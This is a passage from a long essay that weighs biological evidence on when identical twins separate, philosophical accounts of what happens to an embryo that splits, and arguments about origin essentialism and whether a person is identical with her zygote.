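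The closest thing to a direct observation of an embryo splitting is a blastocyst with two inner cell masses. Noli, Capalbo and colleagues (2015) studied one in *Discordant Growth of Monozygotic Twins Starts at the Blastocyst Stage*, but could not determine whether a single mass had divided or two had formed separately. O'Keeffe and Mendz acknowledge that observers in IVF programmes have never seen twinning at fertilisation, only at a later stage. This is evidence against their preferred theory, but it is not decisive, because twin zygotes might be hard to tell from an ordinary two-cell embryo.

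O'Keeffe and Mendz's main evidence for the theory is a pregnancy from 2014. A scan at six weeks showed seemingly identical twins sharing a placenta, but by fourteen weeks one was visibly a boy and the other a girl. Genetic tests indicated that two sperm had fertilised one egg, one carrying an X chromosome and the other a Y. The doctors who reported the case thought a single embryo of mixed male and female cells had split at about the blastocyst stage. O'Keeffe and Mendz doubt that a mixed cluster would happen to divide into a mostly male half and a mostly female half, and think the twins were separate from the first cell division. They may be right about this pair, but the case is weak evidence about ordinary twins. This egg had received an extra set of chromosomes and sorted the sets into different cells, whereas an ordinary zygote has no extra set to sort. O'Keeffe and Mendz themselves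 call their model theoretical.

### Can two embryos become one?

Some people have two genetically different kinds of cell spread through their bodies. Since the 1960s, researchers have often explained this by supposing that two embryos fused, making the person a *chimera*. Part of the evidence that embryos can fuse came from experiments in which scientists dissolved the coats of eight-cell mouse embryos and joined them. Some writers have argued that if two early embryos can become one, neither was an individual.

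O'Keeffe and Mendz (2026), in *Appraisal of a Hypothesis on Embryo Fusion and Individuation*, point out that nobody has observed two human embryos fusing into one individual. Researchers inferred that this happens from about fifty people reported between 1962 and 2020. In many of these people, both kinds of cell contained the same genetic contribution from the mother, so these people probably came from one egg and two sperm, as in the 2014 pregnancy. In a study of more than 3,000 blastocysts grown in the laboratory, the outer layers of two blastocysts merged completely on two occasions, each time producing twins inside one outer layer.

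The appraisal is less convincing about the few people whose two kinds of cell may have come from different eggs. O'Keeffe and Mendz object that fused embryos would have too many chromosomes to survive. That is true when two single cells fuse, but two clusters can mingle while every cell keeps its own chromosomes, which is why the joined mouse embryos could live. Natural fusion still looks very rare in humans, and it may never happen. If it never does, Ramsay loses his one reason for doubting the early embryo's moral standing. Even if it does happen, that wouldn't show that the two embryos were not individuals beforehand, just as a merger doesn't show that there weren't two companies before it.

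### Mutations as evidence of the split

When a cell divides, small copying errors enter its DNA, and all of its descendants inherit them. Researchers can therefore use mutations that arose after fertilisation to work out how closely a twin's cells are related to each other.

Hákon Jónsson and colleagues at deCODE genetics, an Icelandic company, sequenced the genomes of 387 pairs of identical twins, along with the twins' parents, spouses and children, for *Differences between germline genomes of monozygotic twins* (2021). The children's genomes helped to date the mutations, because a mutation that is in a twin's blood and was also passed to a child arose before the twin's reproductive cells separated from the rest of the body.

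On average, twins differed by 5.2 mutations from early development. In about 15% of pairs, one twin had a substantial number that the other lacked. Saey's *Some identical twins don't have the exact same DNA* reports that 38 of the 381 pairs had no differences and 39 had more than 100. Those 39 pairs alone would bring the average above ten, so the larger counts must include mutations that the 5.2 average leaves out.

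Progress Educational Trust describes a pair in which every cell of one twin had a mutation found in only 20% of the other's cells. The first twin's body therefore descends from a single cell in the early embryo, while the other's descends from several, some of them closely related to that cell. The geneticist Ziyue Gao, who was not involved in the research, gave Live Science's *Identical twins don't share 100% of their DNA* two possible explanations for lopsided pairs. The embryo may have split soon after it first divided into two cells, or it may have split when it had about a dozen, with one twin getting a clump descended mostly from one cell. The Icelandic team could not test these explanations against Corner's timetable because they didn't know which twins had shared a placenta or a sac.

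Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2025) did have that information for 22 pairs in their preprint, *Clonal dynamics of monozygotic twinning in early human embryogenesis*. For each pair, they identified two early cells from which the twins descended and examined how much each cell had contributed to each twin.

| Pattern | Pairs | Ancestry of the twins' bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Para-identical | 3 | One early cell produced all of one twin, and the other cell produced all of the other twin |
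| Sub-identical | 10 | One early cell produced all of one twin and part of the other |
| Full-identical | 9 | Each early cell produced part of both twins, in similar proportions |

If all identical twins separated at the first cell division, every pair should be para-identical, but only three are. In the rest, some of one twin's cells are more closely related to her sister's cells than to some of her own. Twins who share a placenta exchange blood, so one twin's blood may contain her sister's cells. Yoon and colleagues therefore relied mainly on cheek cells. They also examined a full-identical pair with separate placentas, whose blood had not mixed. Single blood cells from each twin included descendants of both early cells. It is hard to see how that pair could have begun as twin zygotes, unless the two clusters later swapped cells.

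The results partly support Corner. Seven of the eight pairs who had shared a sac were full-identical, compared with two of the fourteen who had not. But among twins with separate sacs, sharing a placenta made no difference. In one such pair who had shared a placenta, the twins' ancestral cells had separated before day five or six, when the cells that form the placenta separate from those that form the body.

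Yoon and colleagues infer that full-identical twins separate after the amnion forms, at about days 8 to 12. The mutations alone show only that the cells of a multicellular embryo were divided between the twins. The late date is inferred from the twins' shared sac, by the same reasoning Corner used. Two full-identical pairs had separate sacs, which suggests that the pattern can also arise earlier. Yoon and colleagues add that twins' cell lineages may separate at a different time from the embryos themselves. The evidence therefore still supports the twinning argument's claim that an embryo of several cells can divide, but the evidence that it can do so for two weeks is still indirect.

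### How uneven is the split?

The sub-identical pairs are the most relevant evidence on whether one twin has a better claim to be the original. In these pairs, the founding cell of one twin appeared about five cell divisions after the founding cell of the other. If Chloe grew from one cell that separated from a larger cluster, and the rest of the cluster became Betty, then the split was asymmetrical and Betty would have a better claim than Chloe to be the original embryo, as in the budding account.

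But a lopsided ancestry doesn't prove the halves differed in size. Suppose an embryo of sixteen cells splits into two groups of eight. Most of the cells in each group form the placenta and membranes, and only a few form the body. If the few that form Chloe's body happen to be sisters, her genome will trace back to a single ancestor cell, even though she started with half of the embryo. Kári Stefánsson, the head of deCODE genetics, thinks chance plays a large part in which cells of the inner cell mass form a person.

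Some more direct evidence that the halves can differ comes from the blastocyst that Noli and colleagues studied, in which one inner cell mass had already formed two distinct tissues while the other had only begun to specialise. *Discordant fetal anomalies in monochorionic multiple pregnancies*, a 2026 review, discusses the hypothesis that twins receive unequal numbers of cells. That hypothesis has little evidence behind it, and was inspired by one pair of girls who differed in *X-inactivation*, the process that switches off one of the two X chromosomes in each of a female's cells. Even the earliest possible split may be uneven. According to *Totipotency segregates between the sister blastomeres of two-cell stage mouse embryos*, the two cells often differ in their ability to form a complete embryo, and their difference in size does not explain this.

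*Quality of Blastocysts Created by Embryo Splitting* describes human embryos that scientists divided on purpose. One group of cells stayed in its original coat, and a technician moved the others one by one into an empty coat. The undisturbed group developed slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the divided embryos became blastocysts at rates similar to whole ones. This shows that artificial splitting can produce two halves that are about equally capable, but not how often natural splitting does.

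## What becomes of the original embryo when it splits?

If an early embryo is only a cluster of cells and not yet a human being, nothing happens to anyone when it splits. But conceptionists believe there was one human being before the split and two afterwards, so they must explain what happened to the original one.

The philosopher Jeremy Skrzypek compares the possible answers in *What Happens When the Zygote Divides?* (*Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, 2024). He thinks every answer has a hard-to-believe implication, but he tentatively prefers the budding account.

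### Two new human beings replace one

Perhaps the embryo ceased to exist, and Betty and Chloe both began at the split. Oderberg holds this view, the *replacement account*, and so did the Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez. It is the remaining option if the embryo can't be both girls and, after a symmetrical split, can't be just one of them.

But each half, taken alone, seems to have everything it needs to be the original. Suppose that the cells that became Chloe had died an hour after they separated. Most people would then say that the embryo had lost some cells and recovered, and that Betty is that embryo. It is hard to see how the survival of the other cells could make this false. Skrzypek quotes Parfit's question about the same puzzle in persons: "how could a double success be a failure?" A defender of the replacement account could answer that splitting disrupts an embryo so badly that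 it always dies, even if only one half survives. Skrzypek is unsure that the evidence supports this. The claim also fits poorly with the fact that embryos can keep developing after a doctor removes a cell for genetic testing.

The account also has odd implications for ages and families. It makes Betty and Chloe a few days younger than fraternal twins conceived on the same night, because fraternal twins begin at fertilisation. It also means that they came directly from the embryo and only indirectly from the couple who conceived it. Grisez mentioned the suggestion that identical twins are the grandchildren of the people we call their parents.

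### Would twinning be a tragedy?

McMahan draws a more serious consequence. He thinks that most opposition to embryo research rests on two assumptions, which are steps 1 and 2 here:

1. Each of us was once an embryo.
2. We matter equally at every time at which we exist, so we mattered as much when we were embryos as we do now.
3. When an embryo splits symmetrically, it ceases to exist.
4. So whenever this happens, someone who matters as much as we do ceases to exist, which is a tragedy.
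5. So we have a serious moral reason to prevent identical twinning, or at least to make sure that every split is asymmetrical.
6. But that is absurd.
7. So steps 1 and 2 are not both true.

McMahan knows of nobody who believes step 5. Efird and Holland point out that couples who learn they are expecting identical twins don't mourn a lost child.

The argument doesn't show which of the two assumptions is false. Someone could keep step 1 and reject step 2, holding that a human being begins at fertilisation but doesn't yet matter as much as a child. This is still conceptionism, but without the usual reason for opposing embryo research.

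McMahan rejects both assumptions. One of his arguments against step 1 concerns rare conjoined twins who have two heads and two minds but share a single set of organs below the neck. He counts them as two persons but only one organism. They can't both be that organism, because then they would be one person, and neither has a better claim to be it than the other, so neither is. If they are the same kind of thing as the rest of us, then we are not organisms either, and none of us was ever an embryo. The argument that the embryo can't be both Betty and Chloe has the same structure. A conceptionist could reply that the conjoined twins are two organisms that share most of their parts.

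Others accept step 5. The philosopher Jim Stone holds that we should prevent twinning if we can, and Oderberg thinks it is appropriate for the parents to mourn. Skrzypek finds this less implausible than it sounds. Nobody had time to form a bond with the embryo, so its end might be sad in the way a stranger's death is. Conceptionists also already have to account for early miscarriages, and the same account should cover twinning. McMahan puts an embryo's chance of surviving to birth at about 30%. At that rate, around 2,300 embryos die for every thousand babies born, and only a few of those thousand births involve identical twins. A conceptionist who can accept the miscarriages can probably accept the much smaller number of embryos lost to twinning.

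But the comparison also helps McMahan. If step 2 is true, most human beings die before birth, and hardly anyone behaves as though this were true. He makes a similar argument about the many thousands of embryos frozen in fertility clinics. He imagines that a dictatorship falls and its secret laboratories are found to contain thousands of frozen children aged three to five, whom volunteers could revive by taking on a burden comparable to pregnancy. McMahan thinks many people would feel that we ought to find a way to save the children, and that some would volunteer. Yet even the most committed opponents of abortion rarely offer to carry a frozen embryo.

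This is evidence about what people believe, and people may be wrong. It is also hard to interpret in the case of twins. Few expectant parents have thought about what happens to an embryo that splits, and those who don't mourn may assume that nobody died. Nor does anyone know how to prevent a split. A better test would be whether conceptionists would support a safe pill that stopped embryos from splitting. Someone who accepts steps 1 to 4 should think that doctors have a strong reason to offer it, even though Betty and Chloe would then never have existed. It's hard to imagine many conceptionists campaigning for the pill, but one who did would be consistent, and McMahan could object only that the result is absurd.

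### Does it help that there are now two?

In the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), one group of members answered the claim that an embryo that can split is not an individual. They argued that if one bearer of moral status can become two, its standing increases. In their example, where there was once only John, there are now John and Jim. They were not speaking for the whole Council, whose members disagreed about embryo research.

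Whether their point also answers McMahan depends on what happened to John. If he survived the split, nobody ceased to exist, and the members have assumed the budding account. If two new boys have replaced him, it isn't obvious that gaining two makes up for losing one. We wouldn't excuse a surgeon who killed an adult patient because the operation produced two healthy babies.

Unlike the patient, an embryo has no memories or plans to lose, and all of its cells may survive the split. So a defender of the replacement account could reject step 4. Ceasing to exist is normally bad because a life stops, but here the life continues in two bodies. Parfit similarly holds that dividing is nothing like dying, but he appeals to the continuity of a mind rather than the growth of cells.

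This seems to be the best reply open to someone who thinks the embryo ceased to exist, but it may create a serious problem for a conceptionist. A common argument against killing an embryo is that killing deprives the embryo of its own future, the decades of life it would have had. If the embryo is neither Betty nor Chloe, their lives are not its future, and a split deprives it of as many decades as killing it would. A conceptionist who says the split was no loss because other people are now living those decades needs a different explanation of why killing an embryo is wrong.

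### One twin is the original

On the budding account, one or more cells separate from the embryo and grow into a new human being, while the original repairs itself and survives. Defenders of this account include the philosophers Patrick Lee and Robert George, who both oppose research that destroys embryos. Its main attraction is that nobody dies. Every successful fertilisation still produces a human being, although some human beings begin by budding instead.

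McMahan accepts this description of an asymmetrical split. If someone took a single cell from an early embryo and grew it into a twin, he says, the original would survive. His argument therefore applies only to symmetrical splits, and biologists don't yet know how many splits are symmetrical.

Suppose that Betty and Chloe's embryo did split into two halves that were exactly alike. The objection to the budding account is that nothing could then make one of them the original. The difficulty would remain even if we knew everything about the cells. Skrzypek considers three replies:

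- Human beings have souls. The embryo's soul stayed in one half, and the other half received a new one.
- Each thing has a property of being that very thing, which philosophers call a *haecceity*, or "thisness". One of the girls has the embryo's, and the other doesn't.
- Nothing *makes* a thing the same thing over time. Betty may simply be the embryo, and there need be no further fact that explains why.

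Skrzypek argues that the soul or haecceity doesn't move when the embryo splits. If Betty is the embryo, whatever made the embryo that individual stayed where it was while another body grew out of it. This is meant to answer the objection that it would be just as arbitrary for the soul or haecceity to go to one half as to the other.

All three replies are coherent, and Skrzypek sees little drawback in accepting one, since there may be independent reasons to believe in souls or something like them. The drawback looks larger for conceptionists who want to rest their case on embryology. They would have to say that one half can be six days older than the other even if the two are alike in every way a biologist could detect.

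Skrzypek ends by asking whether embryos split in more than one way. The replacement account may be right about symmetrical or very early splits, and the budding account about asymmetrical or later ones. This fits the uneven biological evidence, but McMahan's argument would then apply again to every pair of twins formed by a symmetrical split.

### Is one twin the other's parent?

If the embryo is Betty, and Chloe budded from it, then Betty produced Chloe. On this view, human beings sometimes reproduce asexually, and Betty seems to be Chloe's mother.

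Some defenders of budding try to avoid this by defining a parent as someone whose act aims at bringing about a new life. The embryo had no such aim, so the couple would be the parents of both girls. Skrzypek objects that on this definition a woman who conceives through rape is not her child's mother, and a technician who fertilises an egg in a laboratory is the resulting child's only parent. Defining a mother as the woman who carries the child would give both girls the right mother, but it would leave Chloe without a father and make surrogates the mothers of children who are not genetically theirs.

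Skrzypek therefore accepts that the older twin is the genetic parent of the younger one, but denies that this matters in practice, because nobody can tell which twin is older. Even if somebody could, we already know how to treat family relations that don't fit people's ages. For example, nobody expects a boy to behave like an uncle to a nephew who is older than him.

He may be conceding too much. Chloe got her genes through Betty's cells, but half of them came from the couple's egg and half from their sperm, exactly as Dora's did. If genetic parenthood depends on whose egg and sperm a child's genes come from, the couple are the parents of both girls, and Betty only passed their genes on to Chloe. On the same definition, the replacement account would not imply that identical twins are the grandchildren of the couple who conceived the original embryo.

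### Aristotle and the fertilised egg

Playford (2020), in *The Mathematics (and Metaphysics) of Identical Twins*, defends conceptionism with a theory of organisms that goes back to Aristotle. On this theory, an organism's nature shows both in what it can do now and in what it is directed towards becoming. An acorn is directed towards becoming an oak even if a squirrel eats it. A human zygote is directed towards becoming a human adult, so it already has the nature of a human being.

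McMahan objected that an Aristotelian soul is supposed to be the way a body is organised, so an organism's nature must show in its present powers. Playford replies that, on this view, a child who learned to speak would be replaced by a new child, because her powers would have changed. This answers only part of the objection, because a child who can't yet speak already has a brain that can learn to, whereas an embryo has no brain. McMahan could say that gaining the basis for a mind changes what a thing is, even though gaining many other powers does not.

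If the zygote's future abilities help to determine its nature, then perhaps, since it can become twins, its nature is to be one human being or several. Playford answers that being able to undergo something is different from being directed towards it. A tree can become firewood, but trees don't grow in order to be burnt. The cells of an early embryo can develop into any tissue because the embryo has to build many different organs from them, and twinning is a side effect of this ability.

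Playford then applies the theory to both biological models of twinning. On Corner's timetable, an embryo that splits some days after fertilisation was one human being until then, and it either survives as one of the twins or doesn't. Playford doesn't choose between these outcomes. He thinks the answer may differ from one pair to another and that we may never find out, but that our ignorance doesn't make the number of human beings vague.

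On Herranz's model, the fertilised egg's first division produces two zygotes. If this happens by chance or because of something outside the egg, Playford again holds that there was one human being, who either survives the division or doesn't. But if something inside the egg predisposed it to divide into two zygotes, he denies that it was ever a "true" zygote, and holds that no human being existed until it divided, when there were two. He says the same of an egg fertilised by two sperm, like the one in the 2014 pregnancy.

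So there is always a definite number of human beings, but for eggs with such a predisposition the number is zero during the first day. This departs from conceptionism, and the departure may be hard to limit to the first day. Playford's conclusion covers any fertilised egg with an inner predisposition to split into twins. If some eggs are predisposed to split on day six, then for six days they are living embryos that look like any others but are not human beings, and nobody can tell which embryos these are.

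The exception is also hard to reconcile with Playford's remark about firewood. An acorn with a weak shell may be very likely to rot, yet it is still directed towards becoming an oak. Likewise, an egg with a quirk that makes it likely to split could still be directed towards becoming one adult. If Playford dropped the exception, he could say that a human being is present from fertilisation in every ordinary case, and would be left to choose between replacement and budding.

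Another difficulty affects Dora, whose embryo never split. The philosopher John Burgess points out that every embryo gives rise to a placenta as well as a baby. If giving rise to the baby is enough to make the embryo the baby, then giving rise to the placenta seems enough to make it the placenta too, and no baby is a placenta. Playford, like Efird and Holland, compares the placenta to a toddler's milk teeth, which are part of the toddler until they fall out. On this view, the placenta was one of Dora's organs, and the embryo no more became a placenta than it became a liver. This reply is harder to apply to twins, because neither twin is an organ of the other.

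### One human being in two places, or two in one

The remaining accounts all allow Betty and Chloe to have existed since fertilisation, without anyone dying at the split. On the most drastic account, they are still one human being, who now has two separate halves or is wholly present in two places at once. Skrzypek denies that this becomes contradictory when Betty is asleep and Chloe is awake, because one human being can be asleep in one place and awake in another, much as one person can have a hot hand and a cold hand. But the girls aren't connected as a person's hands are, and one could die without the other noticing. And if Betty committed a murder, a judge would have to decide whether to imprison Chloe as well.

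David Hershenov and Rose Koch-Hershenov argue instead that two human organisms, each with its own soul, were there from the start and shared all of their parts until the split. Skrzypek asks what would have made them two, given that they had the same parts in the same place. If two human beings can share a body so completely, we also can't be sure that an adult's body belongs to only one human being.

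Skrzypek also asks what would have happened if the embryo had not split. Both human beings might have gone on sharing a body for life, in which case there could be two people wherever we see one. Or one might have absorbed the other, or the two might have fused into a third, but either would involve somebody's death, which the account was supposed to avoid. Skrzypek thinks only God's foreknowledge would guarantee that two human beings are present in just those embryos that will split, and that relying on it would leave conceptionists with no case to offer people who don't share their religion.

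Some philosophers think that an object is spread out in time as it is in space, so that a person's childhood is a part of her, just as her arm is. This theory allows another account on which there were two human beings from the start. On this *shared-stage account*, Betty and Chloe have their first six days in common, like two roads that run together for a mile and then fork.

Strictly, there were two human beings on day five, since that day was part of both Betty's life and Chloe's. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that in everyday life we count things as one if they share their present stage, and by that count there was one. McMahan's step 3 is false on this account, because two lives stopped overlapping at the split and neither of them ended.

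On this account, if the embryo had not split, there would have been only one human being, just as there is only one road if it never forks. Skrzypek would object that the number of people present on day five then depends on what happens on day six, which he thinks involves the future causing the past. But a later event can make an earlier description true without affecting anything earlier. The war that began in 1914 was the First World War partly because of what happened in 1939. People who find the account hard to accept probably think that the number of human beings in a womb today can't depend on later events in this way.

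### Later stages of one embryo

Efird and Holland argue that the twinning argument succeeds only if objects *endure*, meaning that the whole object is present at each time it exists. If embryos endure, it makes sense to ask which of the two girls is the original embryo, and the answer seems to be neither. Conceptionists can escape the argument by denying that objects endure. The shared-stage account is one way to do this, but Efird and Holland prefer another.

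Efird and Holland use the example of a candle that is straight at nine in the morning and, after some hours in the sun, bent at noon. Nothing can be both straight and bent, yet if the candle endures, the same whole candle was straight at nine and is bent at noon. On the theory they recommend, there is instead a series of momentary candles, each slightly more bent than the last. The bent one "was straight" only in the sense that it has a straight *counterpart* earlier in the series, meaning a stage that stands in the right relation of continuity to it. For embryos, they require continuity in space and time, in causes and in genes.

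On this *later-stage account*, one embryo exists just before the split and two exist just after, both of which have the first as a counterpart. Being a counterpart of something isn't the same as being identical with it, so the account doesn't imply that Betty is Chloe. Both girls can truly say "I was that embryo", in the same sense that anyone can. The original embryo does stop existing at the split, but on this account every embryo stops existing at every moment, so the split is no more reason to mourn than any other moment.

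Efird and Holland compare the three pictures by asking how well each of them fits four things that most people believe about twinning.

| Common belief | Embryos endure | Shared stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An embryo is wholly present at different times | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Before the split there is only one embryo | Fits | Fits only on the everyday way of counting | Fits |
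| Splitting doesn't kill an embryo | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| Just after the split there are only two embryos | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |

The last entry in the table reflects the later-stage account's claim that a new pair of momentary embryos replaces the old pair at each instant. Efird and Holland conclude that this account fits the beliefs better than the shared-stage account does, and as well as the view that embryos endure, a view that rules out conceptionism, at least for twins.

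The scoring favors the later-stage account in one entry. If each embryo exists only for an instant, no embryo is wholly present at different times; it only has counterparts at those times. Changing that entry to "doesn't fit" leaves the later-stage account matching two of the four beliefs, one fewer than the enduring picture and no more than the shared-stage account. The result also depends on treating the four beliefs as equally strong, which Efird and Holland say they are assuming. The table gives a conceptionist who cares mainly about whether anyone dies no reason to prefer either of the last two columns to the other.

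Efird and Holland have a further argument against the shared-stage account. Suppose two embryos fuse and grow into one man, who dies at seventy. On the shared-stage account, two human beings shared his seventy years, so two die when he does. On the later-stage account, only one dies. Efird and Holland think some embryos fuse without anyone knowing, and Playford also accepts that fusion happens, though O'Keeffe and Mendz dispute the evidence. If it does happen, any death might be two deaths on the shared-stage account. But Efird and Holland admit in a note that, on Lewis's everyday way of counting, only one man dies on that account as well, so this is a weak reason to choose between the accounts.

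The later-stage account lets conceptionists say that everyone was once a zygote, including Betty and Chloe. But as Skrzypek points out, they must then give up strict identity over time. The zygote may be a human being, but it is not numerically identical with any human being who is alive tomorrow, whether or not it splits. Dora is then related to her embryo only in the way Betty and Chloe are related to theirs. Some conceptionists oppose killing an embryo because it is the same individual as the child who would be born. If they accept this account, they have to show that being an earlier counterpart of the child gives the embryo the same claim not to be killed.

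## Does having the same origin make two beings the same individual?

If Dora's parents had conceived a month later, from a different egg and sperm, most philosophers would say that the baby would have been somebody else, even if she had also been named Dora. *Origin essentialism* is the view that a thing could not have had a different origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* describes a person's origin as her parents or, more exactly, the sperm and egg she arose from.

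If the view is right, Dora could not have existed without that egg and that sperm. It doesn't follow that any child who came from them would have been Dora, and identical twins are a reason to doubt it.

### Kripke and the Queen

The philosopher Saul Kripke popularized the view in *Naming and Necessity*. Kahn (2025), in *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy*, quotes the central passage, in which Kripke takes Queen Elizabeth II's actual history up to some moment and asks how it could have gone differently from then on. She could have become a pauper, or never have become queen. But he finds it hard to imagine her being born to other parents, and concludes that "anything coming from a different origin would not be this object". Michael Dummett similarly argued that we can imagine a different future for a thing only from the point at which it exists, and a change of parents would have to come before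 that.

Kahn finds the same assumption in work on moral luck, parenthood and gene editing, usually with little defence. Parfit discussed a woman who wondered who she would have been if her parents had married other people, and he relied on this assumption to answer "No one".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Essential vs. Accidental Properties* distinguishes origin essentialism from the weaker, seemingly obvious claim that you would not exist if your parents had never met. If Ed had not lit his cigarette, the house would not have burned down, but it could have burned down in some other way. Similarly, Dora *would* not have existed if her parents had never met, but it is a further claim that she *could* not have.

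Kripke extended the idea from people to all material objects, which he thought could not have originated in any other matter. In *How Not to Derive Essentialism*, Nathan Salmon argues that this does not follow, as Kripke had hoped, from his theory of how names refer. So it needs an argument of its own. The standard one is Salmon's reconstruction of a footnote by Kripke, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Essential vs. Accidental Properties* sets it out for tables. Simplified, it runs like this:

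1. A carpenter makes a table, T, from an oak plank. Suppose that he could have made T from a certain pine plank instead.
2. If T could have come from the pine, then any table that came from the pine would be T.
3. The carpenter could have used both planks, making T from the oak and another table from the pine.
4. In that case the pine table would also be T, so T would be two tables.
5. That is impossible, so T could not have come from the pine.

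Step 2 is a *sufficiency principle* because it treats a certain origin as enough to guarantee a certain individual. It is too strong as stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same wood could have been made into a pedestal table or a folding table, which intuitively would be different tables. So the principle has to mention the carpenter's plan as well as the wood.

Origin essentialists also have to allow for small differences. *Possibilities and the Arguments for Origin Essentialism* points out that a table could clearly have started with a few different molecules. Salmon's thesis allows this, since it concerns only matter that doesn't overlap with what the carpenter actually used. *No route to origin essentialism?* contends that every Kripke-style argument proves too much, even those that avoid a sufficiency principle. The thesis itself also looks puzzling because,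 as deRosset (2009) describes, it is hard to see why one thing's existence should depend on another's as a matter of strict necessity.

Kahn argues against the version about eggs and sperm. In some fertility treatments, a technician uses a syringe to inject a single sperm into an egg. The syringe is part of the embryo's causal history, but nobody thinks that a different syringe would have produced a different child. An origin essentialist has to explain why the sperm matters when the syringe doesn't. Kahn also imagines that the technician takes a second sperm from the same man and replaces its genetic material with that of the first. Kahn thinks that fertilising the egg with this second sperm is just another way of making the embryo that the first would have made.

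An origin essentialist could say instead that only the genetic material matters. Kahn answers that a technician could swap one chromosome for an exact duplicate without changing who the child is. This seems right, but the swap is much like changing a few molecules in the table, and it does not show that Dora could have come from an entirely different egg and sperm. Kahn claims only that nobody has defended the thesis adequately, and leaves open whether it is true.

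### One egg, one sperm, two people

Betty and Chloe came from the same egg and sperm, but they are two people. So coming from that egg and sperm is not enough to make someone Betty, even if Betty could not have come from any others.

Philosophers who want a sufficiency principle for people therefore limit it to *singletons*, children who develop without twinning. On the limited principle, any singleton who came from Dora's zygote would have been Dora. Salmon thinks that very many people share this intuition, and he uses it to name a person who never exists. He picks an egg and a sperm that never meet, and calls the person who would have come from them "Noman". The name works only if there is one particular person they would have produced.

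Limiting the principle to singletons avoids a contradiction, but it doesn't explain why an egg and a sperm determine who Dora is and not who Betty is. Betty grew from some of the original embryo's cells and Chloe grew from others, so perhaps each girl's own group of cells makes her who she is. But then Dora's origin should also include the particular cells that her body grew from, and a body might have grown from different cells descended from the same zygote.

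In *I Am Not the Zygote I Came from*, Lee (2022) bases a new argument against conceptionism on this possibility. He claims that a zygote that becomes a singleton could have become a different singleton, and that no child is therefore the zygote she came from.

### Alice and the two machines

A scanner records the exact state of every part of Alice's body, destroys the body and transmits the record. A distant machine uses the record to build an exactly similar body out of new matter. Lee argues that the woman who has this body is not Alice. His argument is a *branching argument*, because it relies on the possibility of another, equally good successor. If the machines are in Paris and Rome, it goes like this:

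1. Suppose that both machines receive the record, and each builds a body. There are now two women, one in Paris and one in Rome.
2. Neither machine affects the other. So the Paris machine could have built the very same woman if the Rome machine had done nothing, and the Rome machine could have built the very same woman if the Paris machine had done nothing.
3. Compare the case in which only the Paris machine works with the case in which only the Rome machine works. They differ only in the place, the time and which matter the machine used. So if the Paris woman is Alice in the one case, the Rome woman is Alice in the other.
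4. They can't both be Alice, because if two people are distinct in one possible situation, they are distinct in all of them.
5. So neither woman is Alice, even when only one machine works.

Step 2 is the *independence* premise, and step 3 is the *symmetry* premise. Lee defends independence by arguing that if it were false, who the Paris woman is would depend on what a machine does in Rome. That machine might build its body a week later, or too far away for any signal to pass between the two events. Lee finds it implausible that such an event could determine who is standing in Paris.

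The earlier argument, that an embryo cannot be both of the twins it becomes, applies only when there are two successors. The branching argument, if it works, also applies when there is only one, because the possibility of a second would be enough to show that the actual successor is not the same individual as the original.

### Why possible twinning is different

Even though Dora's embryo could have split, Lee argues that the same reasoning does not show that Dora was never that embryo, because symmetry does not hold in her case.

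He compares the embryo to a single cell that is ready to divide but doesn't. If it had divided and only the left-hand cell had survived, that cell would have contained half of the original's matter, and its history would have included the copying and separation of chromosomes. Nothing like this happened to the cell that stayed whole. We can therefore say that the undivided cell lasted all afternoon, and that dividing would have destroyed it.

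Similarly, suppose that half of Dora's cells at birth descend from one cell of the two-cell embryo and half from the other. If the embryo had split at that point, Betty would have grown from one of these cells and Chloe from the other. Dora instead grows from both, so the embryo can be Dora even if it would not have been Betty or Chloe. Lee concludes that the usual twinning arguments achieve little.

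But Lee thinks that the branching argument does apply to an embryo that splits and then loses one half. On his view, Betty would not be the original embryo even if Chloe's half had died, because Betty's half could have died instead, and Chloe would then have had an equally good claim. Defenders of the replacement account can use this to answer Parfit's question of how a double success could be a failure, by replying that a single success would have been a failure too. This answer covers only symmetrical splits, so an embryo that loses one of its eight cells to genetic testing can still be the original.

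### Lea or Mae

Lee's argument against conceptionism requires two possible children whose claims are as alike as those of the women in Paris and Rome. He finds them in a sixteen-cell embryo. In mice at this stage, six or seven cells are usually on the inside and will eventually form the body, while the outer cells will form part of the placenta. The cells can still change roles. When researchers separated the cells of sixteen-cell mouse embryos and put them back together at random, normal, fertile mice developed. Researchers have also made such mice entirely from outer cells taken from two or more embryos. When another team reassembled outer cells from human embryos, the cells formed an inner cell mass, though nobody transferred the result to a womb.

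Which cells end up inside the embryo depends partly on circumstance. When a cell touching the embryo's coat divides, both new cells may stay on the outside. If the cell had turned 90 degrees before dividing, one of the new cells would have ended up inside.

Suppose a zygote naturally develops into a girl called Lea, whose body grows from cells 1 to 6 of the embryo's sixteen cells. If different cells had been on the inside, the same zygote could have developed just as naturally into a girl called Mae, whose body would have grown from cells 9 to 14. Lea and Mae would have had the same genes, but their bodies would have come from different cells.

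Perhaps Mae would have been Lea with a body from different cells, rather than a different girl. To rule this out, Lee describes three further possibilities in which scientists interfere.

| Situation | What happens at the sixteen-cell stage | Who is born |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | Cells 1–6 are inside, and nobody interferes | Lea |
| 1 | Scientists remove cells 9–16 and destroy them, replacing the outer cells with copies of cell 8; cells 1–6 stay inside | Thea |
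| 2 | As in 1, but scientists use cells 9–16 and more copies of cell 8 to build another embryo, with cells 9–14 inside | Thea and Shae |
| 3 | As in 2, but scientists destroy the embryo that would have become Thea | Shae |
| 4 | Cells 9–14 are inside, and nobody interferes | Mae |

Lee argues that Thea is Lea, because Thea's body grows from the same cells as Lea's and in the same way, and only her placenta is different. By the same reasoning, Shae is Mae. But Thea and Shae are two different girls, because both are born in situation 2. So Lea and Mae are also different girls, and one zygote could have become either of them without twinning.

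The branching argument now applies. The zygote develops into Lea in the same way as it would have developed into Mae, so it is Lea only if it would have been Mae. It can't be both, so it is neither. Lee denies that Lea has a better claim to be the zygote because she actually exists. Lee argues that it was an accident which cells ended up inside, and that no pattern of cell division is privileged in preserving the zygote's identity.

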